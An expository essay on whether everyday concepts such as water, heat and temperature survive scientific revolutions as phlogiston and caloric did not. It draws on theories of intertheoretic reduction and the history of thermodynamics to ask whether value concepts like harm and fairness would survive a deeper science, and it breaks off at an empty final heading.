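# Which everyday concepts survive scientific revolutions, and what this suggests about harm, wellbeing and fairness

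## The question and the argument from history

When scientists replace one theory with another, some existing concepts stay in use and others disappear. Greek philosophers counted water among the elements and chemists now describe it as H₂O, but chemists never concluded that water did not exist. *Conceptual Change*, a thesis on the history of the concept of water, traces it from the ancient Greeks into the present century. Phlogiston, by contrast, was abandoned. Eighteenth-century chemists supposed that this substance was present in every combustible body and escaped when the body burned. After Antoine Lavoisier explained burning by the uptake of oxygen, chemists came to think that phlogiston did not exist. Philosophers of science, following Thomas Kuhn, call a change a scientific revolution when a new system replaces a whole system of concepts and their laws, and *Modeling Changing Scientific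 Concepts with Complex Networks* (2026) uses the term this way.

No science has yet settled what harm, wellbeing and fairness are. Neuroscience, evolutionary biology or some theory nobody has thought of may one day redescribe human beings as thoroughly as Lavoisier redescribed fire. Would the concept of harm then survive, as the concept of water did, or be abandoned, as phlogiston was? One way to approach this question is to reason from what happened to other concepts in earlier revolutions.

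### Folk concepts, ontologies and value concepts

A folk concept is one that ordinary speakers use without learning a scientific theory, such as water, heat, life, belief or desire. Folk concepts can still involve a good deal of theory. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) lists once common-sense views that physics overturned: that all things fall in one preferred direction of space, that weight is an intrinsic feature of a body, and that a moving object soon comes to rest if nothing pushes it.

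In *Intertheoretic Reduction*, Paul and Patricia Churchland (1999) use "ontology" to mean the set of things and properties that a theory postulates. Phlogiston, for example, was part of the ontology of phlogiston chemistry but not of Lavoisier's chemistry.

A value concept is one that people use to judge things good or bad, right or wrong. Harm, wellbeing and fairness are value concepts, and they are also folk concepts, since a child can complain of unfair treatment without having read any philosophy.

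### Four things that can survive

The question "Did the concept survive?" is ambiguous because a change of theory can alter any of four things without altering the rest. The first two are the word for the concept and the word's extension, the set of things to which it correctly applies. The third is the inferences people draw with the word, such as from "this is water" to "this will put out the fire". The fourth is how much it matters, to people or in law, whether something falls under the concept.

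Death is an example. Before the twentieth century, according to *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), people defined death as the stopping of the heart. The definition worked because a person whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive, and their brain began to decay. Heart surgery made it possible to stop a heart without these effects. Under the old definition, a transplant surgeon would cause a death at every operation. The word stayed, but its extension changed, because a patient whose heart a surgeon removes and replaces has not died. People could also no longer infer a permanent end from a stopped heart. Death kept nearly all its importance, since it still brings a will into effect and can still make someone guilty of murder.

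Of the four, the word is the poorest guide to what has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Eliminative Materialism* gives the example of "consumption". Doctors no longer use the term as a diagnosis, but it referred to a real disease, now called tuberculosis. A word might also stay in use after its extension has changed. Theodore Arabatzis and Vasso Kindi describe a thesis, which Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made famous in the 1960s, that scientific concepts give way to altogether different ones and that the older concepts and their successors refer to completely different entities. If Kuhn and Feyerabend were right, a word's continued use would be weak evidence that anything else had lasted.

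### Retention, splitting and elimination

People retain a concept when they keep using it and still say that its instances exist, though they may describe them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of light. Physicists identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation and gave up much of what they had believed about it, but they never said that light didn't exist. People can retain a concept even after giving up a major inference they drew from it. *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) likens anguish over a feared loss of free will to anguish over the loss of sunrises after Copernicus. People still watch sunrises, though they no longer infer that the Sun travels round the Earth.

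A concept is split when two or more concepts replace it, each serving some of its purposes. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has argued that psychologists should split emotion. On his account, the everyday category includes automatic responses such as fear or anger, "higher cognitive" emotions such as jealousy or shame, and states that are largely social constructions. He holds that very different mechanisms almost certainly produce these three kinds. Jealousy would still be real if he is right, since a category can be useless to a science even though it has many members. Ordinary speakers may also keep using a word long after specialists have abandoned it.

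A concept is eliminated when people conclude that nothing falls under it and stop applying it. Demons are the standard example, since modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome contain nothing that one could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit. People can eliminate a concept without forgetting it. *Conceptual Corruption* (2022) raises the question of whether people can lose a concept altogether, with phlogiston as a possible case. People no longer say that anything is phlogiston, but the philosopher Richard Joyce observes in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) that they still use the word perfectly well, for instance to say that the chemist Georg Stahl believed in phlogiston.

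Many real cases lie between these outcomes. Philosophers often place them on a scale from smooth to bumpy reduction, according to how closely the deeper theory reproduces the older one.

### The optimistic argument

Philosophers of mind have already had a similar dispute about whether the concepts of belief and desire will survive a finished neuroscience. Churchland describes identity theorists as optimists who expect neuroscientists to find that beliefs and desires are states of the brain, much as physicists found that light is an electromagnetic wave. Eliminative materialists, including Churchland, are pessimists who expect a better theory to replace the everyday one, along with its concepts of belief and desire.

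For value concepts the optimist can argue as follows:

1. Concepts that survived past scientific revolutions shared identifiable features.
2. Value concepts have those features.
3. Coming changes in people's picture of the world will resemble the past ones in the relevant respects.
4. So value concepts will probably survive.

To support premise 1, the optimist must show not only that some concepts survived, but also that the eliminated ones mostly lacked the survivors' features. If phlogiston and demons had the same features as water and light, we couldn't use those features to predict which concepts survive.

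The meaning of "survive" in the conclusion also needs to be settled. Water would still be water if people stopped caring about it, but this is much less clear for harm. Suppose a future physiology picked out exactly the events that people now classify as harms, but nobody saw any reason to avoid them. The concept would still cover the same events, but most people would say it had lost its point.

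In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposes new definitions of goodness and rightness in terms of natural facts. Each redefined concept must keep its central evaluative role, which includes a plausible connection with what would motivate people who reflected on it, and must also help explain empirical facts. Roughly, he defines the morally right as what people would rationally approve if they gave equal weight to everyone affected and knew the facts fully and vividly. He then argues that rightness in this sense helps explain social unrest. A society that discounts the interests of some group builds up a potential for unrest, which can begin while every member of the society, including the members of that group, still believes the society is just. If that is correct, injustice itself helps explain the unrest, independently of people's opinions about it.

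Railton's account requires giving up the idea that morality gives every rational agent a reason to act, whatever that agent wants. He thinks people can live with this loss, and he continues to speak of right and wrong. By the definitions above, this is retention with a lost inference.

### The pessimistic argument

Joyce regards the same loss as fatal. His book begins with European explorers in the South Pacific who encounter the concept *tapu*, a kind of forbiddenness that involves pollution, spreads by contact and can be cancelled by ritual washing. An explorer who thinks about it will conclude that nothing is tapu, rather than that the islanders are wrong about which things are. Joyce agrees, adds that the explorer's own belief in phlogiston was no better founded, and argues that familiar moral concepts are defective in the same way. This is a moral error theory, the view that moral judgements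 are attempts to state truths but are systematically untrue.

On Joyce's analysis, the concepts of tapu and phlogiston both involve a false non-negotiable commitment, a belief so central to the concept that if it is false, nothing falls under the concept. To test for such beliefs, he imagines a people whose word "schmogiston" is central to their explanations of burning, but who deny that schmogiston is stored in bodies or released from them. If translators would refuse to translate the word as "phlogiston", the belief these people reject is non-negotiable. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the commitment in the moral case is to reasons that bind people whatever their interests and desires, and Joyce argues that there are no such reasons.

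In the form of the optimist's argument, this becomes:

1. Concepts that people eliminated in past revolutions shared identifiable features, above all a non-negotiable commitment that proved false.
2. Value concepts have those features.
3. Coming changes in people's picture of the world will resemble the past ones in the relevant respects.
4. So people will probably eliminate value concepts.

Joyce stops short of this conclusion. In the summary of his book, the answer to whether people should do away with morality, as they did with phlogiston and witches, is "Possibly not", because Joyce thinks they may be able to keep it as a useful fiction. Elimination as defined here has two parts: discovering that nothing falls under the concept and deciding to stop applying it. Joyce argues only for the first, so a pessimist who wants the full conclusion needs some further reason to expect that people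 will stop applying moral concepts.

### What would count as evidence

In both versions, premise 1 is a claim about the past, so historians can check it. They need a feature that they can identify without knowing which concepts survived, which rules out "accurate enough to survive". Then they need to see whether it separates the concepts that survived from those that were abandoned. Some obvious candidates fail. One is agreement among users, since the phlogiston chemists agreed about where phlogiston was found, and Joyce notes that they could point to any flame as an example. Another is being in plain view. Light and warmth survived, but people also thought they saw the sphere of the heavens turning every day, and astronomers gave up that sphere. A feature that separated the two groups in a large sample, chosen without regard to the result, would be good evidence for the premise, while frequent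 exceptions would count against it.

The sample should consist of concepts rather than theories, because a theory can fail while its concepts remain in use. Physicists rejected the common-sense theory of weight, for example, but they still use the concept of weight. Churchland's well-known pessimistic argument is based on theories. Churchland reasons that folk physics, folk biology and folk epidemiology all proved radically mistaken, so folk psychology, which deals with a harder subject, is unlikely to be the exception. Someone could make the same argument about folk ideas of value.

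Stephen Stich, once a supporter of eliminative materialism, has asked how wrong a theory must be before one should say that the things it described do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks there is no agreed answer and that any attempt to give a principled one meets fundamental difficulties. W. V. O. Quine had earlier suggested that there may be no real difference between explaining mental states as bodily states and repudiating them. If Stich is right, whether a past concept counts as having survived depends partly on how people chose to talk, which is a problem for both arguments because they rely on that classification. A clear criterion that matched historians' verdicts would answer his doubt.

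Much of the evidence on premise 2 would come from how people use value concepts, and each concept needs its own examination, since fairness might have a commitment that harm lacks. Joyce and Railton both deny that morality gives everyone reasons regardless of desire, but they disagree about whether the belief in such reasons is non-negotiable. One could ask speakers who have abandoned the belief whether they still call cruelty wrong, or ask whether translators would accept "wrong" for a foreign word that never carried that belief. Yes answers would favour Railton. Joyce admits that his translation test is not a widely usable procedure, so the results might well be unclear. Railton's explanatory claim can be checked in a more ordinary way, against the history of revolts and reforms, and he says that if his empirical sketch fails to persuade, his definitions should fail with it.

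Premise 3 is about the future and is the hardest to test. It would gain support if scientists in new fields either explained value concepts through a deeper theory, as chemists did with water, or dropped them, as chemists did with phlogiston. Some coming changes could affect values indirectly. If neuroscientists did eliminate the concept of desire, for example, anyone who defines wellbeing as the satisfaction of desires would need a new definition. Researchers who study artificial agents call a similar problem an ontological crisis, which occurs when an agent's new world model lacks the terms in which its goals are defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) adds that humans face such crises too.

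Two findings would count against premise 3. The first is that value concepts never competed with scientific theories, because people use them mainly to guide action rather than to explain what happens. Railton considers the possibility that ethics is "deeply different" from the sciences and rejects it, though he grants that nobody can finally refute it. If he is wrong, the record of past revolutions supports neither the optimist nor the pessimist. The second is that the pressure on value concepts will come mostly from new situations. Death needed a new definition because surgeons could do something new, whereas Lavoisier gave a new explanation of fires that had always burned the same way. The more the coming changes resemble the arrival of heart surgery, the less relevant the fate of phlogiston is to them.

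## Smooth and bumpy reduction

One possible difference between surviving and abandoned concepts is where they fall on the scale from smooth to bumpy reduction. Philosophers of science developed this scale while trying to say what it takes for one theory to explain another.

### Deriving the old theory from the new

In 1961 Ernest Nagel proposed that scientists reduce a theory when they deduce its laws from the laws of a more general theory. Robert McCauley, in *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science*, lists the premises that such a deduction needs in the most complex cases:

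1. at least one law of the deeper theory;
2. statements that the initial conditions for that law hold;
3. bridge laws, which connect the old theory's terms with those of the deeper theory;
4. statements that the circumstances are ones in which the bridge laws apply.

Bridge laws matter because the two theories may not share a vocabulary. No law of mechanics contains the word "temperature", so nobody can deduce a law about temperature from mechanics alone. As Ronald Endicott explains in *Reinforcing the Three ‘R’s*, many of Nagel's successors required bridge laws that run in both directions, so that a thing has the old property if and only if it has the new one. They read these laws as statements that the two properties are identical. Without such identities, a reduction would not shorten the list of things and properties that exist.

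A valid deduction from true premises has a true conclusion, so if the old theory is false, at least one of the premises must be false. This is a difficulty for Nagel's account, because old theories are nearly always, strictly speaking, false. Galileo held that a falling body gains speed at a constant rate, but Newton's laws imply that the rate rises slightly as the body nears the Earth. Anyone who wants to deduce Galileo's law from Newton's must add a false premise, for example that gravity is equally strong at every height.

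In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner suggested instead deducing a corrected version of the old theory, which had to be strongly analogous to the original. One of his examples was the gene. Until the late 1950s biologists typically defined a gene as the smallest stretch of chromosome that could mutate, the smallest that could recombine with the partner chromosome, and the stretch responsible for a unit of character. Molecular research showed that these three definitions picked out different stretches of DNA, which geneticists in the 1960s began to call mutons, recons and cistrons. Only the cistron played roughly the role of Mendel's gene. The theory deduced from molecular genetics is therefore a revised genetics, with three concepts in place of one.

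### The corrected image

Paul Churchland, Clifford Hooker and John Bickle turned Schaffner's repair into a general account of when to go on believing in the things an old theory described. Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, reconstructs their model, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the deeper theory and add assumptions that confine it to the circumstances in which the old theory worked.
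2. Deduce a set of laws from these, using only the deeper theory's own vocabulary. These laws are the corrected image of the old theory.
3. Pair the terms of the image with the terms of the old theory, and see how closely the laws match once you substitute one set of terms for the other.
4. Let the closeness of the match settle the ontology. If it is close, say that the old things are identical with the new ones. If it is loose, revise the old concepts. If there is hardly any match, conclude that the old things do not exist.

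Bridge laws play no part in the deduction at step 2. The pairs at step 3 are a list of substitutions, and claims of identity come last, once a smooth reduction has justified them. Nobody deduces the old theory itself, so its errors don't count against the new one. Endicott points out that Nagel could also have avoided this problem by attributing the errors to the added assumptions. But the model described here also covers cases in which the old theory was badly wrong, and it treats reducibility as a matter of degree. Churchland compares reduction with translation, which can be faithful or lame.

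### Temperature in a gas

The best-known example is the reduction of the gas law to mechanics. Suppose n molecules, each of mass m, move inside a cubic box with sides of length L. Assume they obey Newton's laws, take up no room and do not attract one another. A molecule that hits a wall head-on at speed vₓ and bounces back changes its momentum by 2mvₓ. It hits the same wall again after travelling a distance of 2L, which takes 2L/vₓ, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mvₓ²/L. Dividing this force by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mvₓ²/V, where V is the volume of the box.

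For n molecules the pressure is n times the average of this amount. Molecules also move in the other two directions, and no direction is special, so the average of vₓ² is one third of the average of the full squared speed, v². The total pressure P therefore obeys the law

PV = (2n/3)(mv²/2).

The last bracket is the average kinetic energy of a molecule, that is, its energy of motion. So far nothing has mentioned heat. But physicists already had a law for gases that did:

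PV = μRT.

Here μ is the amount of gas in moles, R is a constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. Both laws equate PV with an amount of gas multiplied by one further quantity. Since n and μ measure the same amount in different units, the only real difference is that one law has average kinetic energy where the other has temperature. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

mv²/2 = (3/2)(μR/n)T = (3/2)kT,

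where k, Boltzmann's constant, is the gas constant for a single molecule, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, the average energy is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The figure is the same for every gas that obeys the law. Helium molecules at 300 K move more than twice as fast as nitrogen molecules, which is why physicists matched temperature with energy and not with speed.

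The equation alone shows only that the two quantities rise and fall together, as temperature and the height of the mercury in a thermometer do. Churchland and Churchland identify the two quantities because average kinetic energy turned out to have all the causal properties that physicists had attributed to temperature, at least in a gas. The derivation also helps explain why real gases depart from the old law at high pressure, when the molecules are so crowded that their size and mutual attraction matter.

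### Placing cases on the scale

Kepler's laws of planetary motion are near the smooth end of the spectrum. His third law relates the time a planet takes to go round the Sun to the size of its orbit, using the same constant for every planet. In Newton's version, the constant depends on the combined mass of the Sun and the planet. Even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the two versions almost agree, and Newton's theory still includes planets, orbits and periods.

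In *Post-Structuralist Angst*, a review of Bickle's version of the model, Endicott (2001) places Newtonian mass in the middle of the range from smooth to bumpy reduction. For slow bodies, special relativity yields laws that no ordinary experiment could distinguish from Newton's. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two formulas for momentum differ by about five parts in a billion, but at nine tenths of the speed of light the relativistic value is more than double the Newtonian one. Churchland and Churchland put more weight on a change in what kind of thing mass is. Newton treated it as a property that a body has on its own, but on their reading of relativity it is a relation between the body and a frame of reference. Many physicists now use the word only for rest mass, which is the same in every frame. How smooth the reduction looks therefore depends on which relativistic quantity one pairs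 with Newton's mass.

Phlogiston is at the bumpy end because, according to Churchland and Churchland, Lavoisier's theory lacked the resources to reconstruct phlogiston or its supposed laws.

These placements agree with what people kept and dropped, but that is weak support for the criterion, because the people who devised it already had these cases in mind. Other cases are less tidy, such as the aether, the all-pervading medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled. Their successors kept James Clerk Maxwell's equations for the waves and gave up the medium. A theory's laws can evidently survive while part of its ontology goes, so closeness has to be scored for each concept separately. Bickle's version allows for this by letting some elements of an old theory have counterparts while others have none. But if a concept's score is simply whether it has a counterpart,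 the criterion comes close to restating the verdict on whether the concept survived. To be informative, it would need a list, made beforehand, of the principles that matter most to the concept.

Philosophers also disagree about where the same case belongs on the scale. Churchland and Churchland treat temperature as a prime example of smooth reduction, whereas Wright (2000), in *Eliminativist Undercurrents in the New Wave Model of Psychoneural Reduction*, reports that reductionists who expect psychology to need revision put it near the middle, since no actual gas obeys the ideal law exactly. Wright adds that it is hard to distinguish a very bumpy reduction from an outright replacement under the New Wave model. The scale therefore doesn't answer Stich's question about where to draw the line. This is a serious gap for value concepts, since we would like to predict whether people will revise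 the concept of fairness or abandon it.

### Endicott's objections

Endicott's main objection is that the model is still open to an older argument against reduction. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor had argued that no bridge laws connect psychology and physics, because one mental state can take many physical forms. Pain in an octopus, for example, may involve quite different tissue from pain in a person. Bickle replied that his kind of reduction needs no bridge laws, since the deduction stays inside the deeper theory. Endicott answers that step 4 reintroduces them. If a smooth reduction shows that two properties are identical, then a thing has one if and only if it has the other, which is a bridge law. Where no such law exists, the reduction cannot be smooth, and psychology would belong at the bumpy end with phlogiston.

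The concept of harm would probably be eliminated too. A broken leg, a stolen wage and a ruined reputation are all harms, but they seem unlikely to share a physical property that everything harmless lacks. By the same reasoning, we would have to eliminate the concept of an amplifier, since engineers can build amplifiers from very different parts. Endicott considers elimination on that scale absurd and treats this as an objection to the model.

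Defenders can reply that a reduction may hold for one domain at a time. Churchland and Churchland observe that temperature takes different physical forms in a gas, a solid and empty space, yet nobody concludes that physics cannot explain thermodynamics. All the forms count as temperature because they interact and obey the same laws of equilibrium. This seems to meet the objection, but physicists describe the pattern that unites these forms in the language of thermodynamics, so mechanics alone does not fully replace the older concept.

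Endicott also denies that the corrected image comes from the deeper theory alone. Molecular biologists arrived at the cistron by looking for a structure that did the gene's job, so Mendel's theory helped shape its own image. A defender can answer that an idea's origin doesn't determine its place in a deduction. Even so, the example suggests a close match may partly reflect how hard scientists looked for one. In that case, they might keep a concept because they valued it and make the reduction smooth afterwards.

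In *Reinforcing the Three 'R's*, Endicott adds a category between reduction and replacement for theories that people can neither reduce as a whole nor do without, although each individual thing they describe is physical. On this view, every particular harm might be a physical event even if the general concept of harm matched nothing in physics.

### The case against folk psychology

Churchland expects folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, to fall near the bumpy end. He argues that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or the ability to catch a ball on the run. It does worst with learning, which it treats as the handling of beliefs, even though infants must first learn how to handle beliefs. He adds that it has barely improved since Sophocles and that its scope has shrunk, since people once explained the wind and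 the sea by attributing moods to them too. Physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience increasingly fit together, but folk psychology does not fit with them. He concludes only that elimination is a serious possibility.

Many philosophers replied that neuroscience cannot displace folk psychology, because folk psychology describes an abstract organisation that brains and other systems might share. Churchland parodies this defence using alchemy, which explained the properties of metals by spirits such as "mercury". An alchemist could have redefined being possessed by mercury as tending to shine, melt when heated and so on, whatever the underlying matter, and then declared alchemy safe from chemistry. Since the same defence would have saved alchemy, it cannot show that folk psychology is sound.

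### Rivals at the same level

McCauley (1986), in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, offers a different defence, which does not assume that folk psychology is sound. He argues that the scale mixes two kinds of comparison. Phlogiston chemistry and oxygen chemistry were successive theories at one level of description, whereas psychology and neuroscience coexist at different levels, with psychology describing larger and more complex systems. Successive theories at one level are rival explanations of the same phenomena, so when they match badly, scientists discard one. A bad match between levels has the opposite effect. McCauley quotes William Wimsatt's remark that the harder the translation becomes, the more irreplaceable the upper-level theory is, because scientists have no other practical way to handle the regularities it describes.

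McCauley finds no precedent in the history of science for elimination across levels. Even though thermodynamics matches the mechanics of molecules very well, no one has proposed denying that pressures and temperatures exist. In his later paper, he limits the claim to large-scale eliminations of theories in established sciences and grants that levels are hard to tell apart when a science is young.

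He also explains why researchers at the lower level have reason to keep the upper one. In the 1980s Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, an artificial neural network that learned to convert English text into speech sounds. To test whether its learning resembled human learning at all, they used a century-old finding from psychology that people remember material longer when they space out their practice. They trained the network on random strings of letters and found the same effect. The psychological finding was a useful check because psychologists had reached it independently of any theory about networks.

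The alchemy parody is less of a problem for this argument, since McCauley can say that alchemy lost to a better theory of the same metals. But atomic chemistry also described metals in finer detail than alchemy did, so someone could say that a lower-level theory eliminated alchemy. The vital spirit of early biology raises a similar doubt, because chemists helped to discredit it. McCauley allows for such influence but holds that it works through changes in the upper-level science. His claim risks becoming true by definition unless historians can assign levels without looking at the outcome.

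McCauley still thought that experimental cognitive psychology, which studies the same human activities at the same level, might make common-sense psychology disappear. He expected any change to be gradual, partly because psychologists themselves still explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Something loosely resembling the everyday view might survive, as Galileo's law of fall survives for short drops near the ground.

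On this view, physics or neuroscience alone would not remove value concepts. If an employer cheats someone, a complete account of that person's brain would describe part of the same episode in finer detail, without competing with the judgement that the employer acted unfairly. A competitor to fairness would be another way of judging how people treat one another that worked better for settling disputes and dividing goods. It might come from psychology, economics or moral argument. Joyce's error theory is a threat of this sort, since it challenges moral judgements through the reasons they presuppose and does not depend on a finer-grained theory.

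McCauley's historical claim offers only limited reassurance about everyday ideas of harm and fairness, because it concerns established sciences, which are protected by their own journals and research methods. The fact that value concepts guide conduct does not guarantee that they will survive either. Churchland argues that folk psychology seems to set a standard only because people happen to value most of the patterns it describes, and that they may come to value others. However, McCauley (1993) reports in *Brainwork* that Churchland no longer wanted to eliminate normative epistemology, the study of how people ought to form beliefs, and hoped instead that the sciences would transform it.

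### Judging smoothness in advance

Churchland and Churchland concede that people can rarely tell in advance whether a new theory will be able to reconstruct an old one. From 1864 to 1905, physicists widely expected to explain electromagnetism by the mechanics of the aether, but relativity ended the attempt. Astronomers expected mechanics or chemistry to explain why stars shine. Mechanical or chemical energy would have run out within tens of millions of years, and Lord Kelvin was willing to believe the stars were no older than that, despite the geological evidence. Nuclear physics eventually provided the explanation.

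Reductions have also succeeded unexpectedly. Before Maxwell, hardly anyone would have guessed that a theory of electricity and magnetism could account for light. This weakens Churchland's argument from isolation, because the concept of light was also unconnected to the theory that later absorbed it. A concept's lack of connections today is poor evidence that it will have none later. Patricia Churchland adds that scientists revise theories at neighbouring levels to fit each other, so a reduction can become smoother or bumpier over time.

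For these reasons, van der Burg and Eardley (2000) argue that the case for eliminating folk psychology depends on the promise of a completed neuroscience, though they allow that a mature one might be enough. Chemistry supports the weaker requirement. Physicists have derived only its basics from quantum mechanics, and only approximately, but that is enough to make them confident about the rest. Deciding whether the concepts of harm and fairness survive would likewise require the main principles of a deeper theory, but not every detail. It would also require a list of the principles that the theory had to reproduce, which philosophers could draw up now. The list might include the principle that people can be harmed without knowing it, or that a fair judge treats like cases alike.

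## Heat, temperature and caloric

Churchland and Churchland place heat at the smooth end of the scale and list caloric fluid among the things scientists eliminated. Many chemists of the late eighteenth century believed that heat was this fluid. The same change of theory therefore kept the everyday concept of heat but removed the main scientific explanation of it. But the everyday concept changed between about 1600 and 1800, as investigators divided a single notion of hotness into three: how warm a thing feels, its temperature, and the quantity of heat it takes in or gives out.

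### From felt warmth to temperature

People could tell hot things from cold ones long before thermometers existed, but touch responds to several properties at once. A block of metal and a block of wood left outside on a winter night have the same temperature in the morning, yet the metal feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that nobody could isolate temperature from the other influences without an instrument.

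Inventors built the first thermometers in the early 1600s. According to Norsen, users thought these devices measured how warm things feel, which caused no trouble while they compared similar things, such as two glasses of water. Other comparisons gave puzzling results. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used a thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer. In 1710 an experimenter blew air from a bellows onto a thermometer and found that the reading stayed the same, although moving air feels cool.

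Users came to regard the thermometer's reading as a property in its own right, one of several that affect how warm a thing feels. Norsen attributes this to the instruments' usefulness in medicine and the study of weather. Users had some reason to conclude instead that the instruments were faulty. The Whipple Museum's *Early Thermometers and Temperature Scales* explains that thermometers from one Florentine workshop agreed with each other, but those of different glass-blowers did not.

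### Quantity of heat

A thermometer shows how hot a body is, but not how much heat it took to warm it. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black drew this distinction clearly. According to *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*, a thesis on scientific realism, Black began thinking about it around 1760, while considering earlier experiments by Daniel Fahrenheit and others. He concluded that equal masses of different substances need different quantities of heat to warm by the same number of degrees.

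If someone stirs 100 grams of mercury at 80 °C into 100 grams of water at 20 °C, the mixture settles at about 22 °C. It would settle at 50 °C if both substances needed the same heat to warm by one degree, but mercury needs only about a thirtieth as much as water.

Melting ice separates the two quantities even more sharply. When Black heated a block of ice, he found to his surprise that neither the ice nor the water running off it became any warmer. Suppose a heater supplies 100 joules a second to 100 grams of ice at −10 °C, and no heat escapes:

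1. Warming a gram of ice by one degree takes about 2.1 joules, so the ice reaches 0 °C after about 21 seconds.
2. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules, or 33,400 joules for the whole block. For the next five and a half minutes the thermometer stays at 0 °C.
3. Once the ice has gone, the temperature rises again, by one degree every four seconds or so.

The heat absorbed in step 2 would be enough to warm the same water from 0 °C to 80 °C. So mixing 100 grams of water at 80 °C with 100 grams of water at 0 °C gives water at 40 °C, but replacing the cold water with ice at 0 °C gives 200 grams of water at 0 °C.

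Black called the heat that does not affect a thermometer latent. People had to give up the assumption that adding heat to a body always makes it hotter. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, point out that physicists still distinguish latent heat from heat that raises temperature, but explain the distinction differently. Black supposed that a fluid combined with the particles of water. On the modern account, the energy breaks bonds between molecules and becomes potential energy, so the molecules do not move any faster on average.

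### The caloric theory

Antoine Lavoisier, who had overturned the phlogiston theory, named the fluid caloric and developed the most influential theory of it. In this theory, caloric is weightless, and nothing can create or destroy it. Its particles repel one another but are attracted to ordinary matter. The theory explained that heated bodies expand because the added caloric pushes their particles apart, and that gases are springy for the same reason. It also explained that heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones because caloric spreads out until it reaches a balance.

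Supporters of caloric disagreed about latent heat. William Irvine, a student of Black's, held that caloric has only one state and that a body's capacity for it increases when the body melts. The usual analogy is a bucket that grows wider, so that it needs more water to stay at the same level. Irvine and Black disagreed about the mechanism, but both needed to distinguish temperature from the amount of heat.

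The French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected Isaac Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton had assumed that air stays at a constant temperature while a sound wave squeezes and stretches it. The speed would then be √(P/ρ), where P is the air's pressure and ρ its density, or about 280 metres per second at 0 °C. The true figure is about 331. Laplace proposed that the compressions happen too fast for heat to escape, so the squeezed air warms up and pushes back harder. His correction multiplies P in the formula by about 1.4, which gives the right answer.

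In 1824 Sadi Carnot analysed an ideal engine, a cylinder of gas that goes through four stages. The gas expands slowly while touching a hot body, then expands further while insulated and cools to the temperature of a cold body. A piston then compresses the gas, first while it touches the cold body and then while it is insulated, until it regains its original temperature and volume. Hot gas pushes harder than cold gas, so the expansion yields more work than the compression uses. Carnot concluded that no engine working between the same two temperatures could do better, whatever substance it contained. He compared the flow of caloric from hot to cold with the fall of water from a height.

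### How physicists gave up caloric

According to Mendoza's *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* (1961), standard histories credit Count Rumford and Humphry Davy with destroying the basis of the caloric theory. While supervising the boring of cannon in Munich, Rumford noticed that the cannon and the metal chips became very hot. In 1798 he argued that friction could produce heat without limit, and that no body could contain an unlimited amount of a material substance. A year later Davy reported melting ice by rubbing two pieces together.

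Neither experiment was decisive. The supply of heat from boring is not unlimited, because friction eventually wears the metal away, and a caloricist could reply that boring squeezes caloric out of the metal. Davy's critics could say that caloric had leaked into the apparatus. Those who thought heat was the motion of particles could not yet explain why heat seemed to be conserved when people mixed hot and cold liquids.

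A change in optics may have done more damage to the caloric theory. Experiments showed that radiant heat reflects and refracts like light, and many physicists inferred that heat and light had the same nature. This inference supported the caloric theory while physicists thought light was a stream of particles, but counted against it once they accepted Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. According to the historian Robert Fox, most scientists in the 1820s said they did not know what heat was, and they finally abandoned caloric in about 1850.

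By then James Joule had measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. In modern units, it takes about 4.2 joules to warm a gram of water by one degree. If work and heat can each be turned into the other, then heat alone is not conserved, though energy is. Carnot's result survived this change, but not his picture of the engine, which followed the caloric theory in assuming that all the heat leaving the hot body arrives at the cold one. For every 1,000 joules of heat it takes in, an ideal engine working between 100 °C and 0 °C turns about 268 into work and passes only about 732 to the cold body.

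### What the kinetic identity covers

Churchland and Churchland give "Heat is identical with mean molecular kinetic energy" as a typical identity from a smooth reduction, but their gas-law derivation supports only a narrower claim about temperature. When 100 grams of ice melts, it absorbs 33,400 joules while the mean kinetic energy of its molecules stays the same. The mean also doesn't measure how much heat a body can supply, since a lukewarm bath can melt far more ice than a cup of boiling water. Physicists now use "heat" for energy that passes between bodies because their temperatures differ.

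Even the identity for temperature is limited. It works for simple gases at ordinary temperatures, but not for the radiation that gives empty space a temperature. A more general definition uses entropy, which Ludwig Boltzmann related to the number of ways in which a system's parts can be arranged. If W is that number, the entropy S is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If E is the system's energy, its temperature T is given by

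1/T = ΔS/ΔE,

the entropy gained for each unit of energy added, with the volume held fixed. Energy flows between two bodies as long as the transfer increases their total entropy, and the flow stops when 1/T is the same for both.

This definition also applies where motion plays no part. Take ten atomic nuclei in a crystal, each a tiny magnet that can point with or against a magnetic field, and suppose pointing against it takes one unit of energy. With no energy, there is one arrangement. With one unit there are 10, with two there are 45, and with five there are 252. With six units there are only 210, so adding energy now lowers the entropy and the temperature is negative. Such a system is hotter than any ordinary body, because energy passing from the magnets to the body raises the entropy of both.

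Norsen argues that physicists kept a single concept of temperature through both the kinetic and the entropy redefinitions. The entropy definition extends the concept to new cases and explains why the kinetic definition works for gases. This is evidence against Kuhn and Feyerabend's thesis that a concept and its successor refer to entirely different things.

### Did the successes depend on caloric?

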